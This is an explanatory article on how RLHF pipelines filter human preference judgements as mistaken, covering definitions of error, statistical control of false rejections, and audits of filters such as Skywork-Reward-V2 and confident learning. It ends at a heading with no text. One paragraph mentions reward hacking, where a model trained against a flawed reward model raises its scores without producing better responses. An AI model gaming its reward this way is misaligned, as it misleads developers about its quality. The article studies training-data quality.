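# Controlling error rates when training pipelines reject human feedback as mistaken

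## How training uses human feedback and why pipelines reject some of it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use it after a model has learned to produce fluent text, to make the model more helpful, more truthful and less harmful. Some judgements are mistaken because people slip, misread a response or click at random. Many training pipelines therefore use a filter, an automated step that scores each judgement and rejects those that look wrong. Filters also reject some sound judgements. Controlling a filter's error rate means setting the score threshold for rejection so that the loss of sound judgements stays within a limit the developer has fixed in advance.

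Human judgement matters most where no program can check the answer. In mathematics and programming, a program can verify a sum or run a piece of code, and developers use the results as a training signal. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no easy way to check a story's creativity, pace or plot.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Feedback usually takes the form of a comparison, in which a person reads a prompt and two responses and chooses between them. This person, called an annotator, may be a paid worker or an ordinary user. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a typical arrangement. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about any task they liked, saw two replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. For a separate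 data set on harm, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic largely let the workers use their own intuition about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When its researchers judged some of the same pairs, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. We can't tell from this disagreement who was wrong, or whether anyone was.

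People cannot grade the enormous number of responses that a training run generates. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores of responses A and B into the probability that an annotator prefers A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

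If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A response that leads by one point has a 73% probability, and one that leads by three points has a 95% probability. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives the standard loss as the negative logarithm of the recorded choice's probability, averaged over all comparisons. A choice that contradicts the current scores weighs much more in this loss than one that agrees with them. If one response leads by three points, a recorded choice of the other pushes on the score difference about twenty times as hard as a choice of the leader. Comparisons that contradict the reward model therefore do the most damage if they are mistaken and teach the model the most if they are genuine.

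The main model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the main model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of itself. The scores take the place of annotators' judgements at this step. *CleanRM* (2026) describes how mistaken preferences bias the reward model and, through it, the main model. This step can also magnify the errors, because training for high scores can lead the main model to produce responses that the reward model overrates. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) traces some reward hacking, in which scores rise while the responses get no better, to reward models that have memorised erroneous patterns. Some developers skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the comparisons, but mistaken comparisons still push it towards the worse response.

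### Why pipelines reject feedback

Cleaning feedback means deciding which items look unreliable and what to do with them. Yeh and Li (2025) separate these decisions in *Clean First, Align Later*, which benchmarks 13 cleaning methods. They either remove an unreliable item or flip its recorded choice. Other pipelines give doubtful items less weight.

Pipelines commonly suspect that a comparison is mistaken when a reward model disagrees with the annotator. In an early version of this method, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained several reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders, then averaged the differences between their scores for the chosen and rejected responses. For about 25% of the data, the average favored the response the annotator had rejected, which the paper treated as a possible sign of an incorrect preference. Yeh and Li tested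 a similar method with eight reward models. They removed the 10, 20, 30 or 40% of comparisons with the lowest average difference and reported whichever share gave the best result. They also tried a committee of six publicly available reward models, which rejected a comparison by majority or unanimous vote.

Both rules can reject genuine choices. A filter that removes a fixed 20% of a data set in which only 5% of the choices are mistaken must reject at least three genuine choices for every mistaken one. When the Bradley-Terry formula gives one response a 60% chance of being preferred, it predicts that four in ten annotators will genuinely prefer the other, which even a perfect reward model will score lower.

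A second method uses a general-purpose language model as a judge. Yeh and Li prompted GPT-4o to score both responses and treated the annotator's choice as incorrect if the other response scored higher. They presented the responses in random order because such judges tend to favour a position.

Other filters compare annotators with one another. For HelpSteer3-Preference, a data set from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings per pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than 2. They reasoned that a wide spread means either that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. Only the second is a mistake. The procedure also removes a lone dissenter's rating from the pairs it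 keeps, even if the dissenter noticed something the others missed.

Some pipelines exclude comparisons in which the annotator had only a weak preference. Anthropic's interface let workers state how strongly they preferred a reply, and the 2022 data set includes only comparisons above the weakest available strength. The excluded choices were close, and nobody claims that they were wrong. According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of public documents on six families of models, Meta dropped pairs with similar responses when it trained the reward model for Llama 3. Abuse is another reason to filter feedback. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports obtaining 10,000 examples of bot and adversarial activity that Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots, had flagged in its own preference data.

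It is hard to tell how much of this happens inside the largest companies. Chalkidis found data filtering "very under-specified" across the documents, and the most recent ones do not mention how the developers use human-collected data, if they use any.

### One pipeline in detail

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented large example. The company Skywork AI gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and cut them down to train a family of reward models, which it released openly in July 2025. Over 99% of the comparisons contain prompts or responses that language models wrote.

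The work had two stages. Stage 1 started with 80,000 pairs and added fewer than a million more, drawn from a pool that included every pair humans had originally labelled. Stage 2, which was automatic, handled the remaining tens of millions of pairs.

Stage 1 ran for eight rounds. Fewer than 20 annotators verified pairs of responses. They had to check facts with a search engine and could consult language models, but they made the final judgement themselves. They discarded a pair if they could not tell which response was better. The verified pairs formed a "gold" set. In each round, the team trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled, then tested it on the gold set. For each gold pair that exposed a weakness, the team retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unverified pool, taking more where the reward model had done worse. Language models labelled these pairs, with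 similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples, and the team added them to the training data for the next round.

Stage 2 involved no human annotation. It used the best reward model from stage 1 together with a gold reward model, which the team trained only on human-verified pairs so that it would approximate human preferences. The checks went as follows:

1. If the best reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 0.5, the pair needed no new label. Otherwise language models judged it afresh, by the same procedure as in stage 1.
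2. The pair stayed in the data only if the gold reward model agreed with the recorded choice, and either the best reward model or the language-model judges agreed with it as well.

The pipeline kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. Given the sizes of the stages, at most about a million of the discarded pairs could have come from stage 1. The 14 million is therefore not a count of human judgements that software overruled, although the same checks would work the same way on human judgements.

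Liu and colleagues tested how much human input contributed by removing parts of the pipeline in the first round of stage 1. Human curation raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while curation by language models alone raised it by 0.1, which they note could be chance. Showing the language models similar human-verified examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with plain language-model annotation. The results come from only one round of eight, since the team lacked the resources to repeat the whole process, but they suggest that a filter not based on verified human judgements may achieve very little.

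The team also tried to reuse the discarded pairs by flipping the recorded choice in some of the 14 million and adding these to the 26 million. A reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 88.6 across seven benchmarks with the flipped pairs and 85.8 without them. A gain of that size is good evidence that many of the discarded choices were the wrong way round, but weak evidence about any particular choice, because the average can rise even if a minority of the flipped choices were originally sound. Liu and colleagues did not verify the flipped pairs because they lacked the budget, and they state that not all the discarded pairs were incorrect or useless.

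### Rejection as a statistical test

Every filter described so far reduces an item of feedback to a score or a vote and applies a cut-off, but the cut-offs have no stated limit on how often they reject sound feedback. A standard statistical way to set such a limit is to treat each item as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the feedback is genuine, meaning that it meets the pipeline's stated definition of a sound judgement. By default, feedback is genuine if it follows the instructions and the annotator would stand by it on reflection. The filter discards an item only when the evidence against the null hypothesis is strong enough to reject it.

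The framing has precedents outside preference data. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start from a reference set free of outliers and test each new item against the null hypothesis that it comes from the same distribution. Yu, Ma and Liu (2023), in *Delving into Noisy Label Detection with Clean Data*, use multiple testing to find wrong labels in training data, given a small subset with clean labels. To apply this idea to RLHF, a developer would build the reference set from comparisons that people had verified as genuine. Such a test can also flag sound judgements of an unfamiliar kind, because it detects items that look unlike the reference set.

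Each test has four possible outcomes:

| | Filter keeps the item | Filter rejects the item |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback is genuine (null true) | Correct acceptance | False rejection (type I error) |
| Feedback is mistaken (null false) | Missed mistake (type II error) | Correct rejection |

The false rejection rate is the share of genuine feedback that the pipeline rejects (the upper right cell). The catch rate, which statisticians call power, is the share of mistaken feedback that it rejects (the lower right cell). For a given score, a stricter cut-off lowers the false rejection rate but also lowers the catch rate.

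A p-value puts the scores of different filters on a common scale. If higher scores mean more suspicion, an item's p-value is the probability that a genuine item would score at least as high. For example, if 2% of genuine comparisons score at least as high as a given comparison, its p-value is 0.02. According to Bates and colleagues, a p-value is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true (here, that the item is genuine), the chance of a p-value at or below *t* is no more than *t*, for every *t* between 0 and 1. A filter that rejects items with valid p-values at or below 0.05 will therefore reject a genuine item at most 5% of the time.

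In a batch with no mistakes, about one item in fifty will have a p-value of 0.02 or lower even though every item is genuine, so a p-value of 0.02 does not mean that the item has a 2% chance of being genuine. The reward model's probability estimates how often annotators choose a given response. It is not a p-value, and a cut-off of 0.5 on it puts no particular limit on false rejections.

A filter that runs thousands or millions of tests can reject many genuine items even if each test has only a 5% risk of rejecting a genuine one. If 1,000 of 10,000 comparisons are mistaken, a filter that tests at the 0.05 level and catches 60% of the mistakes rejects 600 mistaken comparisons and up to 450 genuine ones on average, so up to 43% of its rejections are wrong. The proportion is higher in cleaner data. If only 100 of the 10,000 comparisons are mistaken, the same filter catches 60 of them and may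 reject 495 genuine ones, so nearly nine in ten rejections are wrong even though the false rejection rate is still 5%.

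## Deciding which feedback counts as mistaken

Developers need a rule for recognising mistakes before they can say that, for example, 1,000 of 10,000 comparisons are mistaken. They need the same rule to measure a filter's false rejection rate, because they have to identify the genuine feedback before counting how much of it the filter rejected. They can choose from at least four rules, counting a judgement as mistaken if the annotator would retract it, if it breaks the written instructions, if most other annotators disagree with it, or if an expert disagrees with it.

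### Four definitions and how to check them

A developer has to go back to the same annotator to find out whether that person would retract a judgement. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and reasons, including their own, without names, and marked whether each reason made sense. They upheld 88.6% of their own reasons, but at least one annotator rejected a reason of their own on 188 of the 500 items.

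When a pipeline checks feedback by asking annotators a second time, it must not show them their first answer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare chatbot responses and justify their choices. On four trials each, the justification page presented the other response as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised the response they had rejected. A pipeline that shows annotators their recorded choices and asks them to confirm would probably miss most slips.

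*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people rejudged 75 real comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called that response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

A changed answer doesn't show which answer was a slip, or whether either was. If everyone had a settled preference and slipped 20% of the time, the two answers would match in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). They would match just as often if people had no settled preference and chose one response 80% of the time depending on what caught their eye, even though none of those choices would be slips. The rate of changed answers also depends on the protocol. The VariErr annotators withdrew about 11% of their judgements, while these ten people changed 32% of theirs. The tasks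 differ, but it is also easier to accept that a reason makes sense than to make the same choice twice.

Checking a judgement against the written instructions requires a reviewer and rules specific enough for a judgement to violate. Anthropic's 2022 instructions left the meaning of "helpful" largely to the workers' intuition, so hardly any choice could violate them. A program can do some of the checking. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) counts a preference as an annotation error when the chosen response has a lower quality label than the rejected one, and treats subjective disagreement as a separate category.

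Stricter rules also have drawbacks. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts a study of television violence in which researchers pursued agreement between coders so hard that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as a crime drama. Workers may also pass this check by complying without agreeing. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes insecurely employed annotators who put the requester's wishes ahead of their honest view to avoid losing money.

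The majority definition requires several annotators per pair, and its results depend on which annotators are chosen. Suppose 60% of annotators sincerely prefer response A and 40% sincerely prefer B. Panels of three will split 72% of the time, so a majority rule will mark 24% of all judgements as mistaken when none are. In 29% of all panels, the lone dissenter will prefer A, the more popular response.

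Expert review is most persuasive when the expert knows something the annotator did not, such as whether a piece of legal advice is correct. It settles less on questions of degree or taste. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard, 2024) compared expert and majority labels on a data set of online posts. The two matched 96.6% of the time on whether a post was sexist, but only 84.4% of the time when the labels distinguished 11 kinds of sexism. Pandya and colleagues warn that when an expert decides the labels, they carry that expert's biases.

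### One comparison under each definition

The preference data set MultiPref includes the question "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?", which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, reproduce with two responses. One lists factors to consider and runs to 356 words. The other takes 53 words to say that it depends on personal preference. Suppose that an annotator chose the long one, and that the checks turned out as in this invented example:

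| Definition | Check | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The annotator would retract it | Show her the pair again a month later, hiding her first choice | She picks the long response again because she wanted the factors spelled out | Genuine |
| It breaks the instructions | Look for a relevant rule | One rule says to prefer the shorter of two accurate responses | Mistaken |
| It contradicts the majority | Ask four more annotators | Three of them prefer the short response | Mistaken |
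| It contradicts an expert | Ask a jeweller | The jeweller finds the long response more useful | Genuine |

Adding two more annotators could reverse the majority. Deleting one line of the instructions would make the choice genuine under the second definition, even though the annotator's judgement would be the same.

Real judgements split in the same way. One VariErr item pairs a statement that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with the claim that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction and later withdrew the label, but two of the other three accepted it. Whether the label counts as mistaken therefore depends on whether the test is the annotator's retraction or the majority view of the other annotators.

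The definition also affects which items look prone to error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analysed the VariErr labels under two definitions. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error when labels were compared with the consensus, but only 0.68 times the odds when they were compared with the annotators' own later verdicts. The sizes of these effects are suspect because the measure of ambiguity itself came from patterns in the annotations. But a simpler analysis without that measure also found a difference. Departures from consensus varied mainly from item to item, while retractions varied mainly between annotators, of whom there were only four. A developer would therefore look for difficult items under the first definition and careless annotators under the second.

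### Why annotators disagree with one another

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind two data sets: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs and four annotators for each, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators for each. They looked for pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The authors then read samples of them and sorted the causes into ten categories, allowing more than one cause per pair:

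| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
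| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

By their count, factors such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' errors.

The table supports only the weaker claim that a sensible reason to disagree existed, not that the annotators acted on it. Every category describes the prompt or the responses, so no row covers a mistake by the annotator. The last row covers errors by the model, such as invented facts, which one annotator may catch and another miss. On the necklace question, an annotator who clicked at random could leave the same record as one who likes long answers.

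Reward models tend to miss disagreement among people about which response is better. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested favoured one response about as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed. A filter that relies on such a model will treat many minority choices as clear mistakes, and if the minority comes mostly from one group of people, that group will lose the most feedback.

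Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tested the annotation-error explanation more directly, though on hate speech labels rather than preferences. They used HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified the label. The test used the posts on which annotators had split between "hateful" and "offensive". If careless reading had caused the split, people who chose different labels should have highlighted different words.

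Overlap was measured as the number of words that both annotators highlighted divided by the number that at least one of them highlighted. It averaged 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.770). Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. Many of the annotators who disagreed seem to have read the post the same way but differed on where offence becomes hatred.

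The test can't detect every kind of error. An annotator who highlights the right words and then clicks the wrong label looks the same as one with a different threshold. Annotators who barely read a short post will also show high overlap if it contains one obvious slur. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that, with three annotators per post, a two-to-one split could still come from a misreading.

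Pandya and colleagues estimated how much annotator disagreement is noise. An expert reviewed 100 disagreements from each of two sexism data sets and judged whether a logical reason could justify the minority label. The expert found the disagreement valid in 69% of cases in one data set and 76% in the other, leaving 31% and 24% as noise. Again, this doesn't show whether the annotator had the justification in mind.

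Forcing people to choose can also create disagreement. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, without having to pick a winner. In 70% of these judgements, the participant accepted more than one response. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by at least two of the three people who rated them. The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and independent random acceptances at that rate would produce about 80%. The 70% figure is more relevant to comparisons, because people who would have accepted both responses must still choose one, and two such people can easily choose differently.

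### Why annotators disagree with themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers have too readily interpreted differences between people as differences in values. They say many recorded answers express no stable preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

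Researchers looked for unstable answers in two data sets with ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful prompts were. The researchers used software to find pairs of closely similar items that the same annotator had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

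These figures overstate how often people contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs involved identical responses, and annotators may have had good reason to score the others differently. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts differ in ways that the paper predicts will change the rating. For instance, one prompt asks how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and its partner asks about teenagers.

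The stricter comparisons are still troubling. Three of the PluriHarms pairs make the same request in different words, and on these, 29% of annotators' paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another. The paper identifies 44 cases in PRISM in which someone scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The paper classifies 25 of the 44 as reflecting no real preference, 14 as a preference formed on the spot, 4 as a confused or inattentive rating, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. These cases were chosen for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't show how common each type is overall.

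Unstable answers can skew the ratings in one direction rather than average out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Such a filter would remove a more lenient point of view along with the noise, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

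Ratings may overstate how inconsistent people are when comparing responses, since someone whose use of a scale drifts can still rank two responses the same way every time. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that choices between responses are unstable too, although it comes from only ten people. Two people with identical tastes who were each this inconsistent would also agree only about 68% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, and differences of opinion may explain less of that disagreement than it first appears. To separate inconsistency from differences of opinion, a developer needs repeated answers from the same people as well as answers from several people.

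### How the definition changes the test

The definition of "mistaken" determines which items can enter the calibration set, which is the verified genuine feedback that a developer keeps out of the filter's training and uses to set its threshold. Items on which everyone agrees are the easiest to verify, but if the set contains only these, every contested judgement will look unusual by comparison.

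Suppose the filter's suspicion score is the probability a reward model assigns to the response the annotator rejected. This score is usually low on unanimous pairs, and perhaps only 5% of the calibration items score above 0.45. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, a well-calibrated model gives the minority's choice a suspicion score of 0.6. That choice gets a p-value below 0.05, so the filter rejects it even if the annotator would firmly stand by it.

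Now suppose that 24% of the comparisons are contested, as in HelpSteer2, that people split 60 to 40 on each of these, and that no annotator has made a slip. The filter rejects 5% of the choices on agreed pairs and all the minority choices on contested pairs, or 13.4% of the data. If "mistaken" means that the annotator would retract the choice, all of these rejections are false, and the false rejection rate is 13.4% instead of the intended 5%. If it means that the choice contradicts the majority, only the rejections on agreed pairs are false, and the rate is about 4%.

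Developers can unintentionally build a calibration set with too few contested items. According to Zhang and colleagues, the public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples with high disagreement, so a calibration set drawn from it would lack many contested items. Skywork's annotators discarded pairs when they could not tell which response was better. Keeping only the choices that annotators repeat when asked again also leaves too few close calls, because annotators repeat slight preferences less often than strong ones.

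Including contested items adds some genuine choices with high suspicion scores. This raises the threshold, so the filter catches fewer real slips.

### What the designer must write down

Before anyone sets a threshold, the designer of a pipeline has to state which definition applies, who checks it and how. "The annotator would retract it" is incomplete without the interval before the repeat, the number of repeats and an assurance that the earlier answer stays hidden. The designer also needs a third category for contested items, so that reviewers don't have to force them into "genuine" or "mistaken". One workable version is:

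- **Mistaken:** the choice breaks a specific rule in the instructions, or the annotator sees the pair twice more, at least a week apart, and picks the other response both times.
- **Genuine and agreed:** the choice follows the instructions, the annotator repeats it both times, and most other annotators agree.
- **Contested:** the choice follows the instructions, but the annotator's repeats differ from each other, or the annotator repeats the choice and most of the others disagree.

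The contested category covers two situations that need different treatment. If an annotator repeats a choice that others reject, the choice is genuine under the default definition, which requires only that a judgement follow the instructions and that the annotator stand by it. Such choices belong in the calibration set, in the same proportion as they occur in the incoming feedback. If the annotator's choice changes when the comparison is repeated, nobody has verified it as either genuine or mistaken. The designer should count these unverified choices separately and say whether the reported error rate includes them. A "no preference" button would prevent some of them, since people who can't decide between two responses would no longer have to pick one.

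## How often existing filters are wrong

Once a developer has defined a mistake, people can check a filter's rejections and count how many were justified. Researchers who clean preference data seldom do this. Yeh and Li ranked their 13 cleaning methods by training a model on each cleaned data set and scoring its responses. They acknowledge that these scores can't show how many unreliable comparisons a method found or how many reliable ones it removed. They also read 50 of the HelpSteer2 comparisons that their committee of reward models had rejected by majority vote. Many had poor prompts, such as only a greeting, and some had correct labels.

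Most direct measurements of how often filters are wrong use data other than human feedback, and none of the filters measured came with a limit on its error rate.

### Flagged comparisons in Anthropic's data

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, audited HH-RLHF, the comparisons that Anthropic released from its 2022 work. Their filter takes its name from the Shapley value, which divides credit among the members of a team according to what each one adds. Here the "team" is a group of similar comparisons, and the filter measures how each one changes a language model's prediction of the annotator's choice:

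1. Software finds the 15 comparisons with the most similar prompts.
2. A language model reads the comparison and assigns a probability to the annotator's choice. It does this once without help, then 15 more times, each time with one of the similar comparisons and its recorded choice as an example.
3. The filter averages the 15 changes in log-probability and standardises the result against the averages of the neighbouring comparisons.
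4. It flags the comparisons whose scores lie furthest from the median in either direction. A very low score means that the choice conflicts with choices on similar prompts. A very high score usually means that the model found the choice implausible to begin with.

In the test split, the filter flagged 450 of 8,552 comparisons. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed each flagged comparison beside the neighbour that contradicted it most, and judged whether either recorded choice was objectively wrong. It was instructed not to count toss-ups. It faulted the flagged comparison 31.5% of the time, against 18.4% for comparisons picked at random. For example, it faulted an annotator's preference for a reply that suggested a test drive to a user who had been drinking and asked about driving home.

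If Gemini's verdicts are correct, about 68% of the flags were wrong. The same figures imply that the test split contains roughly 1,570 mistaken comparisons, of which the filter flagged about 140, or 9%. It also flagged just over 300 of the roughly 6,980 sound comparisons, a false rejection rate of about 4.4%. A developer who looked only at this rate would think the filter was careful, because the rate doesn't measure what share of the flags were wrong.

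Gemini's verdicts are a weak standard, however. Song and colleagues gave the same pairs to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, and any two of the three arbitrators agreed on only 60 to 68% of them. Gemini found a contradiction in 38.4% of pairs, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. Random verdicts in those proportions would agree 53 to 57% of the time.

Differences in how strict the arbitrators were about calling a label wrong can't explain most of their disagreement, although Song and colleagues give strictness as the main cause. If the three had ranked the pairs in the same order and differed only in where they drew the line, any two would have agreed on at least 87% of pairs. They must have disagreed about which labels were wrong as well as how many. Random variation within each model doesn't explain most of the disagreement either, at least for Gemini, which gave the same verdict on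 90 of 99 training pairs when it judged them again.

The share of wrong flags depends heavily on whose verdict counts. Gemini alone confirmed 191 errors, some of them in the neighbours rather than the flagged comparisons. At least two arbitrators confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. Even if all of these errors were in flagged comparisons, at least 74% of the flags would be wrong by majority vote and at least 91% by unanimous vote. The true figure could also be lower than 68%, because nobody asked the annotators, and Gemini may have cleared slips that they would have retracted.

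As further evidence for the verdicts, Song and colleagues had three smaller models pick the better response. They disagreed with the annotator on 73 to 83% of the errors that Gemini had confirmed, compared with about 37% of all test comparisons. But they also disagreed with the annotator on 53 to 61% of the flagged comparisons that Gemini had cleared, so a filter that rejected every choice that any one of these models disagreed with would have discarded more than half of the cleared comparisons. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the models and the arbitrators may agree partly because language models share biases.

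Their training experiments show why an improvement in the trained model is poor evidence that a filter is accurate. The filter flagged 8,500 comparisons in the training split, and Gemini judged that 4,969 of them were not errors. Deleting nearly everything the filter had flagged raised the trained model's accuracy on the test split from 68.45% to 68.79%, while deleting only the errors that Gemini had confirmed raised it to 68.76%. Accuracy was almost the same even though the first approach deleted thousands of comparisons that the second kept. Both gains were also smaller than the 0.41-point difference between two training runs on a third version of the data, in which the team had corrected the errors.

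*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) describes a filter for pairs of grammar corrections labeled by language models, not people. The filter keeps a pair if three language-model judges all prefer the same correction and discards it if they split two to one. Four people judged 50 kept pairs and 50 discarded ones. Where they reached a consensus, it matched the label on 77.4% of the kept pairs and 57.9% of the discarded pairs. Most of the discarded labels that people could settle were therefore right, but their accuracy was not much better than chance, so discarding them may have done little harm to the training data.

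### Confident learning and the errors it misses

Confident learning is a common method for finding wrong labels in data that people have sorted into categories. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, start with a model that predicts the category of each item without having trained on that item. For each category *j*, they set a threshold equal to the average probability the model gives to *j* across the items that carry the label *j*:

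$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \text{ labelled } j} \hat{p}(j \mid x)$$

An item with some other label is a suspected error if its probability for *j* reaches this threshold. If an item reaches the threshold for more than one category, the most probable one counts. Suppose that photographs labeled "dog" have an average dog probability of 0.8. A photograph labeled "fox" with a dog probability of 0.85 is then a suspected error.

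The paper proves that the rule flags every wrong label and no correct ones under two main conditions. The chance of a wrong label must depend only on the item's true category, and the model's probabilities must be close enough to ideal ones. A developer can't check the second condition without knowing the true labels, and when that condition fails, the proof sets no limit on how many correct labels the rule wrongly flags.

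The first condition fits comparisons poorly. If the two responses appear in random order, the only categories are "the first is better" and "the second is better", so the condition implies that people are as likely to get an obvious comparison wrong as a close one. But *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people repeat slight preferences less reliably than strong ones.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) did an early large check of the method's flags in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They ran the method on ten well-known collections of images, text and audio, and had five crowd workers examine each flagged item, except in the two largest collections, where the workers examined a sample. On average across the collections, 51% of the flags were right. The figure was 15% for MNIST (handwritten digits), 54% for ImageNet (photographs; 2,916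 of 5,440 flags) and 90% for AudioSet (sound clips). The workers saw only flagged items, so the check couldn't measure how many wrong labels the method missed.

The definition of an error mattered here too. Northcutt and colleagues counted a flag as right if fewer than three of the five workers supported the original label. Of the ten collections, IMDB is the closest to a choice between two responses, because its film reviews are labelled only positive or negative. By this rule, 725 of its 1,310 flags (55%) were right, but a majority of workers chose the opposite label for only 173 (13% of all the flags). The workers reached no majority on the other 552.

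In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) could also measure what confident learning missed. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies, in 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Its creators never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own. Seven volunteers then checked every label over about two years, and the project lead reviewed each one they rejected or were unsure about. On a sample of 1,500 documents, the reviewers agreed with a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

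The test split has 40,000 pages, and the review found 11.8% of their labels either wrong or impossible to settle. Larson and Leach counted both kinds as wrong when they scored confident learning, which they ran with 11 models. It flagged few pages, from 2.2% to 6.6% depending on the model. Between 39.7% and 57.1% of its flags were right, and it caught only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels. These figures imply a false rejection rate of between 1% and 4.5%.

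The most accurate of the 11 models produced the most reliable flags but found the smallest share of the wrong labels. A cruder rule, which flags every page where the model's prediction differs from the label, found 23.5 to 38.4% of the wrong labels, and its flags were nearly as reliable.

Larson and Leach attribute the misses to the pattern of the errors. Confident learning checks each label with a model trained on the same labels, so it works only if most of them are right. About 31% of the test pages in the letter category had wrong labels. Of the mislabeled letters in the whole collection that reviewers could assign to a better category, 84% were memos. A model trained on such data learns to label those memos as letters with high confidence. The method found 12% of the wrong labels among letters, compared with 36% among product specifications, where only 3.4% of labels were wrong.

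Preference labels can also share a fault. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examines RewardBench, a test for reward models. For some of its chat questions, RewardBench's creators compared answers from two models, marked the one from the model with the higher overall win rate as better, and then checked the ranking by hand. One prompt is a request to play a climber on the summit of Everest. The answer marked better begins by explaining that an AI has no emotions, while the answer marked worse is written as the climber. If a training set contained many labels like this, a reward model would learn to favour such disclaimers, and a filter built on it would be more likely to flag correct labels.

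### Removing suspected spammers

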